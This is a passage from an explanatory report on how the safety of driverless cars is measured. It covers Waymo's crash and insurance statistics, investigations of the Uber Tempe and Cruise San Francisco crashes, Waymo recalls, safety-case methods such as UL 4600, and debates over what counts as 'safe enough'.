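| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. Waymo's choice of area seems fairer, because people in quieter suburbs do not face the same traffic as a taxi in the city centre. But its benchmark depends on a model of how risk varies from place to place. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers, so using the corrected IIHS rate there would lower Waymo's overall reduction from 82 percent to about 71 percent.

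Teoh and colleagues also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers found only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to tell whether cyclists are safer around Waymo's cars.

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

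At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, several vehicles, including a Waymo, collided in San Francisco in what NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

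The Dallas crash happened after the period covered by Waymo's latest figures, which leaves two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough for a statistically useful comparison, but the IIHS data allow a rough one. On surface streets in the four areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be 6 percent. The confidence interval for Waymo runs from one fatal crash every 38 million miles to one every 1.1 billion, so its fatal crash rate could be anywhere from slightly above the human rate to about 1/25 of it.

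*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a less favourable calculation. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by September 2025 by two deaths. He got one death every 64 million miles, which is worse than the US average of about one every 80 million. This comparison has the same flaw as the one in the two-car example. The US average counts each death once over the miles of all vehicles, whereas Waymo's figure counts a death in full against a single vehicle in the crash. At the IIHS rate for crashed vehicles, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes in 127 million miles.

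Raifman agrees that Waymo has driven too little for a clear conclusion. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks about 2 billion miles would be enough, which is similar to the distance needed to show that a car halves the death rate. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that distance, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

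### Insurance claims

Insurance claims measure harm independently of police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have used them in two studies led by Luigi Di Lillo. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found reductions of 88 percent for property damage and 92 percent for bodily injury, according to Waymo.

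These studies count liability claims from other people, so they measure blame more closely than crash rates do. If a driver hits a Waymo stopped at a red light, the crash counts in Waymo's injury statistics, but that driver's insurer would usually pay. The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Modern safety equipment such as automatic emergency braking therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

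Waymo employees helped write both studies, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them because insurance data are hard to obtain. The number of claims also depends on whether injured people pursue them. The insurance results still support the crash data, because they do not depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported to police.

### Fleets with unknown mileage

No other US company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi subsidiary, that a person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, but we can't tell which company was safer without Cruise's mileage.

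Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox reported five injury crashes, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small cities, reported two. Some of these vehicles had safety drivers. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI. Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot judge the causes. The distance its cars drove is also unknown, so the months without a reported injury crash are little evidence of how safe they are.

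Chinese fleets may have driven about as far as Waymo's. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had completed more than 118 million driverless miles. Over that distance, a fleet would have about 80 injury crashes at Waymo's US rate and about 440 at the human benchmark rate for the same US cities. China publishes no crash data that would show which figure is closer to Apollo Go's record. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that government censors also remove public posts about crashes and malfunctions.

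### Can outsiders trust the comparison?

Waymo's staff choose the benchmarks and write most of the studies, and the company supplies its own mileage. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of self-driving safety and lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the crash and location data it publishes online. The IIHS study came out six months later and partly addresses Liu's objection, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage. That reliance seems a minor risk, because Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to create an 82 percent reduction where none existed.

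Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone ran into a Waymo from another direction, and in two the Waymo was not hit. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. Waymo wrote the crash descriptions, but they fit the IIHS finding that its cars seldom strike other vehicles.

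Comparing Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, sets a fairly low standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than people have does not in itself make a car safe. In simulation, Waymo compares its software with an attentive driver, but it says it cannot do so for real crashes because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

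The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, which may make Waymo's record look worse by comparison. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, adjusting for time of day would raise the benchmark.

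Empty cars lower the injury rate because fewer people are there to be hurt in a crash. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. In the IIHS study, 81 percent of crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied ones. Waymo points out that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag deployments and injury crashes both fell by 82 percent, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

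The record does not cover freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from the human data. This makes the comparison fair for surface streets, but a low crash rate on streets with 35 mph limits does not show how the cars would respond to a stopped vehicle when driving at 65 mph.

The crash rates also reflect the work of remote staff, who answer questions when a car meets something it cannot interpret. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that anyone making a safety claim must explain "the nature of human babysitting". Waymo cites an audit by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. An audit of this kind does not show how many crashes the staff prevent. Passengers' safety depends on the cars and the staff together, but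 their combined record may worsen if the fleet grows faster than the staff.

### Harm that crash rates leave out

Crash data don't include failures that end without a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where the traffic lights had gone out and blocked major junctions. Waymo also recalled its software that month because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A blocked junction can delay an ambulance, and a car that passes a stopped school bus may avoid a crash only because no child is crossing.

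Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it can leave out serious ones. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison excludes it. The rule is consistent because police data have the same limit for human drivers. It still leaves out part of the risk if driverless cars are more likely than people to stop in dangerous places.

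Crash rates also reveal little about passengers' safety apart from the driving. Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft to argue, in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. Passengers' actions can also cause crashes. Of the 45 serious crashes covered in an earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, three happened because a passenger opened a door into someone's path.

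Robotaxis may increase traffic, so a lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes in a city either. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 percent lower than that of human drivers, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. A ride that replaces no human driving, because the passenger would otherwise have walked or not travelled, adds some crash risk however safe the car is.

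## Failures that earlier checks did not prevent

Crash rates give little information about why a particular failure happened or why testing did not reveal it first. Investigators can often work this out from the car's own recordings. For less serious failures, the main source is the recall filing, which the manufacturer itself writes to describe a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. Recalling a driverless fleet usually means updating its software.

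### Tempe, 2018: an unexpected place to cross

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental ADS and a test driver in the driver's seat. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

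The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. A car travelling at 45 mph can stop in about 40 metres, so there was plenty of room, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
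| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, which was the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. It then predicted her path from the usual behavior of the new class, assuming that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

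Uber's automated driving system (ADS) recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the ADS to delay emergency braking for one second while the software rechecked the hazard or the test driver took over. After that second, the ADS would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the ADS sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard within 0.2 seconds of recognising the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 15 mph.

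The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the rest, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

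Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used dummies on a closed course to train its drivers for this, but had not prepared its software for it. A few simulations or track tests with a person pushing a bicycle across the road could have exposed the problem.

Online verification might also have prevented the crash, because the software had detected the pedestrian's approximate position for most of the 5.6 seconds before impact. If the reachable set of an unknown object had allowed for walking in any direction, it would have extended into the car's lane well before she got there. But if developers had narrowed the set by assuming that nobody crosses outside a crosswalk, the proof would have relied on the same mistaken assumption as Uber's software.

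### San Francisco, 2023: what to do after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned investigations by the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and included both in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024).

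Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the car would have had to start braking at that moment to miss her. An attentive human driver would probably have hit her too.

The more serious failure came afterwards, when the car drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore registered a side impact and, as programmed, tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not recognise this as a place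 to stop. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but that record contained no information about how a car would behave with a person trapped beneath it. Collision-avoidance tests would not have helped much either, since they usually end at the first impact. Cruise needed simulations that continued after the impact, with the victim in many positions.

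A proof could also have been useful here. A developer could require that, after any contact with a possible pedestrian, the car stay still until a person confirms that it is safe to move. Engineers could then prove that the control logic obeys this rule whatever position the software estimates for the victim. The rule would work only if the car detected the collision, as the Cruise car did, and recognised that the object might be a person. Cruise's software already treated anything the car hit as a possible person unless the object was a vehicle or something else large.

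The day after one of its cars hit and dragged a woman, Cruise briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody pointed it out in those meetings. Employees played, or tried to play, a full video and waited for questions, but internet problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive later resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

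Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm did not interview the regulators, so it based its finding about intent mainly on employees' recollections and company documents.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars ran into chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). No one was injured. The software had failed to detect some of the barriers properly and had responded badly to others.

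Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024. The company finished installing the updated software in December 2024 and formally recalled the old version, which had run on 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025. Waymo says that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The last one it lists happened on 11 December 2024, while the update was still being installed across the fleet. Waymo does not state which version that car was running, so the collision does not show whether the update worked.

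A closed gate is easy to describe and cheap to set up on a test track. A chain is harder to simulate because it is thin, and a simulator that makes it too visible to the sensors would give false confidence that the vehicle can detect one.

### School buses: a clear rule and no collisions

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the signals stop. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

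Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two aims. The cars were supposed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had worked together until Waymo released new software in August 2025 that changed how the ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned about this kind of side effect, in which a change to prediction unintentionally affects how a car follows a traffic rule. Testing the new software on older school bus scenarios might have revealed the problem before release, if some of them triggered the conflict.

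The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations were dangerous but never appeared in Waymo's crash statistics. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school.

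The rule on stopping for school buses is easier to formalise than most traffic rules. A filter like the one in SANDRA could reject any plan that takes the car past the bus before the lights are off and the stop arm is in. In the incidents Waymo describes, the cars were already stopping for the bus, so the software had evidently detected it and the filter would have had the information it needed. The filter would not help if the car failed to detect the lights.

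### Checking whether the fix worked

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But according to The Washington Times, Austin officials said that five of the 19 school bus violations had happened after Waymo told them it had updated the software. The NTSB is investigating two further incidents in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026.

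On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

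Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The defect was present for about eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the update, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update. If there were 20 violations in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60 percent. Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because the police do not see every violation and schools were closed for part of the period. The incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, and NHTSA is now trying to find out what caused the later ones.

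A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. If the old software drove on too early in one encounter in 500, Waymo would need 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three, that the new rate is lower. Showing a tenfold improvement would require 15,000 such encounters. Waymo could simulate many of them, varying the type of bus, the layout of the road and the behaviour of the children.

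Replaying only the known failures is a weak test of new software. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. But Uber had changed the software with that crash in mind, so the result gives little evidence about other pedestrians. Similarly, an update could stop Waymo's cars from passing a bus to get out of its way, but they might still pass it for some other reason.

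### Floods, roadworks and police signals

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Better perception would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in how the car responded.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Such a restriction is quick to apply and needs no new driving software, but it depends on weather information and maps to identify the risk before a car arrives.

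Roadworks on freeways have been harder to deal with. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on a single day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what followed. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then updated its software and resumed freeway driving in June.

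Seven such events in one day are an example of the clustered failures that shared software can cause. Testing on open freeways would have given almost no warning of them.

The problem has since returned in some form. Rivers reported on 30 November 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo issued a second recall of the same vehicles because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Hand signals are difficult to specify because officers gesture in different ways and their instructions can override a green light.

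### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did the software detect the hazard? | Main failure | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Yes, but it kept reclassifying her | Wrong assumption about where people cross, and poor supervision | Test drivers often met people crossing there or elsewhere outside crosswalks |
| Cruise, San Francisco | It detected the impact but misplaced the victim | Missing scenario, then incomplete disclosure | None described |
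| Waymo, barriers | Not always | Poor detection or response | Similar collisions from 2022 onwards |
| Waymo, school buses | Usually | Conflicting aims after an update, then an incomplete fix | More incidents from September 2025 |
| Waymo, flooded road | Yes | Wrong response | None described |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks | Not always | Wrong priorities or poor recognition, then an inadequate first fix | Six events in April 2026 |

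In several of these cases, the car had detected enough to act safely, so developers need to test the car's responses as carefully as its perception. In four of the six cases, the company had seen warning signs before the later failures. Using those signs to design new tests or set temporary limits on driving might have prevented more harm than driving another million ordinary miles.

The right test is easy to name after a failure, though. Uber could have tested for a woman pushing a bicycle across that road, but before the crash this was one of a huge number of scenes it could have chosen. The cases are also a selective sample, because investigators look into failures that somebody has reported. The first federal investigation into Waymo and school buses began with a media report, and NHTSA may never have learned of similar violations that nobody witnessed.

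Case reports cannot show how common a failure is, because that requires a complete count of the failures and a measure of how often the situation arises. A rough estimate is possible for collisions with barriers. If all 16 known collisions involved cars without a driver, they amount to about one every 3.5 million miles over the 56.7 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven by January 2025. At that rate, a million-mile test would have had a 75 percent chance of including none. No such estimate is possible for school buses, flooding or roadworks, because the recall filings do not include the number of times that cars handled those situations correctly.

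## How developers and regulators combine the evidence

No single method would have caught every failure described so far, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, which is made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car yields to pedestrians in its ODD". Evidence is a proof, a test result or a driving record. The argument explains why, and under what assumptions, the evidence supports the claim.

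### One claim about pedestrians

Suppose a developer claims that its car yields to pedestrians, meaning that nobody crossing the road has to stop or jump back because of it. No test can show this directly for a whole city, so the developer divides the claim into smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the ways people cross | Traffic law, crash records, test drives | The developer overlooks one, as Uber did with people crossing outside crosswalks |
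| The car can stop for any pedestrian on its object list | Formal proof | She moves faster than the proof assumes, or the brakes are weaker |
| Pedestrians get onto the list in time | Labelled recordings, dummies on a test track | The tests include few people who are half hidden or lying down |
| The whole software yields in many variations of a crossing | Closed-loop simulation | Simulated people or sensor data differ from real ones |
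| The real car behaves like the simulated one | Track runs that repeat some of the simulations | The runs are few, and the dummies are not people |
| The car yields in service | Fleet records | Much of the record comes from older software |

Each kind of evidence partly fills a gap left by another. The proof assumes that the object list is correct, and the perception tests check that assumption. The track runs check the simulator's accuracy.

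A developer needs all of these methods. If the target is at most one dangerous failure per million crossings, 300 track runs without a dangerous failure rule out only a failure rate above one in 100, by the rule of three. Three million such crossings in simulation would be enough, but only if the simulator is accurate. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each meet 20 crossing pedestrians a day would record three million real crossings in 75 days. But if the company releases new software every six weeks, each version records only about 1.7 million. The developer must then argue that some of the data from older versions still applies, probably by comparing the versions in simulation, which is again subject to the reality gap.

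### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, is the main standard for safety cases of this kind. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and misuse by passengers, along with common mistakes in arguing about them. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Someone independent of the development team must assess the safety case.

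Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim to be false. For the pedestrian claim, an indicator could be how many times per 10,000 crossings a person had to step back. If that number rises above the level assumed in the safety case, the developer must fix the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. A similar indicator for school buses might have alerted Waymo sooner.

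Developers choose their own targets under UL 4600, so two cars could both conform to it and have quite different crash rates. Compliance is voluntary in the United States.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) set out its safety framework, the methods and decision process it applies to each release. In 2023, the company published its approach to the safety case, which documents the framework and tests whether it is sound. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses.

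Some of Waymo's criteria concern the car's predicted performance. The company compares its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated emergencies, and compares the software's predicted collision rate with that of human drivers. Other criteria cover traffic rules, improper stops, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. The rest mostly concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs.

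Each method's owner reports on how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result.

The board can attach conditions to its approval. It can limit the weather in which the new software drives, cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles among cities or release the software to a few cars at first. These limits reduce the harm that an undiscovered fault can do and give the company time to compare real driving with its predictions.

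No formula combines the twelve results, because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet express such different risks as one number. They also say that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. This is reasonable, since a cybersecurity weakness and a collision rate have no common unit. But it also lets senior managers explain away a poor result, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the paper gives no targets.

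Because of this secrecy, nobody outside Waymo can tell why its process did not prevent the school bus failures. The criterion for traffic rules, published in May 2025, includes success rates per encounter for the rules that Waymo prioritizes. Three months later, the company released the software that drove its cars past stopped school buses. Perhaps school buses were not a priority, or the tests missed the conflict between the car's two aims, or the predicted failure rate was within the target. Each explanation would call for a different change to the process.

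Waymo has had one outside review of its safety case programme, by TÜV SÜD, which also audited its remote assistance. According to Waymo (2025), TÜV SÜD read policy documents, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, a general standard on how to structure them. The audit covered how Waymo writes and manages its claims. Waymo mentions no independent test of the car, so the audit is evidence of an orderly process and only indirect evidence that the car is safe.

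### Aurora's tree of claims

Aurora, which began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, has published its safety claims as a tree. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, resilient against misuse and attack, and made by a trustworthy company. Engineers divide each of these into smaller claims until they can attach evidence to them.

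Before the launch, Aurora told investors what share of the work on these claims was complete for its first route. This figure makes progress easy to follow, but it covers only planned work, so it can reach 100 percent without anyone having considered a hazard that is missing from the tree. Waymo's overall judgement is less exposed to this mistake but harder to check. Neither company publishes enough evidence for an outsider to redo the assessment.

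Tech Brew (2024) reported that Gatik, which delivers freight by truck, had announced a third-party audit of its safety case and that the findings would be made public.

### Four meanings of "safe enough"

A safety case has to end in a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo acknowledged in 2025 that the industry has no agreed way to determine when a car is ready, and there are at least four competing standards.

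| Standard | Where it appears | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | A German government ethics commission (2017), much of the industry | The average includes drunk drivers and hides who gets hurt |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | UK law, the new UN rules | Somebody has to define that driver |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | ISO standards, Waymo's criteria | It has no fixed threshold |
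| No group made worse off | A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission | Data on small groups accumulate slowly |

A fleet can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 60 of them in vehicles and 40 among pedestrians. Driverless cars then replace those drivers and cause 70 deaths a year, 20 in vehicles and 50 among pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30 percent, but pedestrian deaths rise by 25 percent. If the extra pedestrians died because the cars did not slow down beside parked vans, the fleet would also fail the comparison with a careful driver.

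Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a human driver but argue that this is not enough. They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a new car with automatic emergency braking can crash less than the average older car even if its driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car driven by a person. They cite an analysis of one supervised driving feature that found an adjusted crash rate 11 percent higher with the feature on than off. A large subsidy is unlikely in Waymo's case, because its advantage in insurance results was almost as large when compared only with recent car models.

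Koopman objects that "absence of unreasonable risk" in practice means "not dangerous enough to be recalled" (*Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, 2025). A recall needs an identifiable defect. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Crashes might rise sharply without engineers finding a particular fault that would justify a recall. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) similarly criticize industry standards for concentrating on specific hazards that are already known.

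He proposes requiring a car to meet each standard separately, so that better protection for passengers could not compensate for running red lights or endangering pedestrians. The thresholds can be set below perfection, and he sees no reason to keep a car off the road once it meets them all.

This would rule out the bad outcome in the pedestrian example, but some constraints are very hard to verify. US crashes kill one pedestrian per 465 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate is no higher. Until then, a regulator would have to rely on injuries, near misses and simulation.

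### Whether waiting costs lives

A strict standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer car off the road. *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, RAND, 2017) estimates this effect by comparing a policy of allowing driverless cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with a policy of waiting until they are nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

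| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10 percent safer | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 percent safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Share of all miles reaches 80 percent | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. The main reason is that cars introduced early replace human drivers for two more decades. Under the model's assumptions, they also improve faster because they drive more.

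Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure a 10 percent reduction in deaths when a service is new. Detecting an improvement of that size would take about 51 billion miles under the RAND formula for test mileage. Kalra herself said that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator who tried to follow the permissive policy might therefore approve a car that was 10 percent worse.

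Koopman and Widen regard early deployment as ethically controversial because it can expose today's road users to danger for the benefit of later ones. They also expect the public to reject deaths that follow a pattern and that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total deaths fall. Kalra agreed that a backlash could halt the industry, and thought the right safety threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

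Waymo's record weakens the assumption that cars must be on sale everywhere before they can become much safer. The company has reached an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes with fewer than 5,000 cars, on surface streets in a few cities. Expanding gradually, and loosening limits as evidence accumulates, avoids much of the choice between early and late deployment. Delay still does harm, however, because people outside those cities wait longer for the safety benefit.

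(RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the report.)

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can check compliance afterwards. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not whether an ADS can drive. Federal law therefore requires no simulation results, test miles or safety case before a driverless service begins. NHTSA relies on crash reports and recalls once the cars are on the road.

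A different problem is that many of the equipment standards were written for cars with a human driver. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying that it met every applicable standard. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the certification, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

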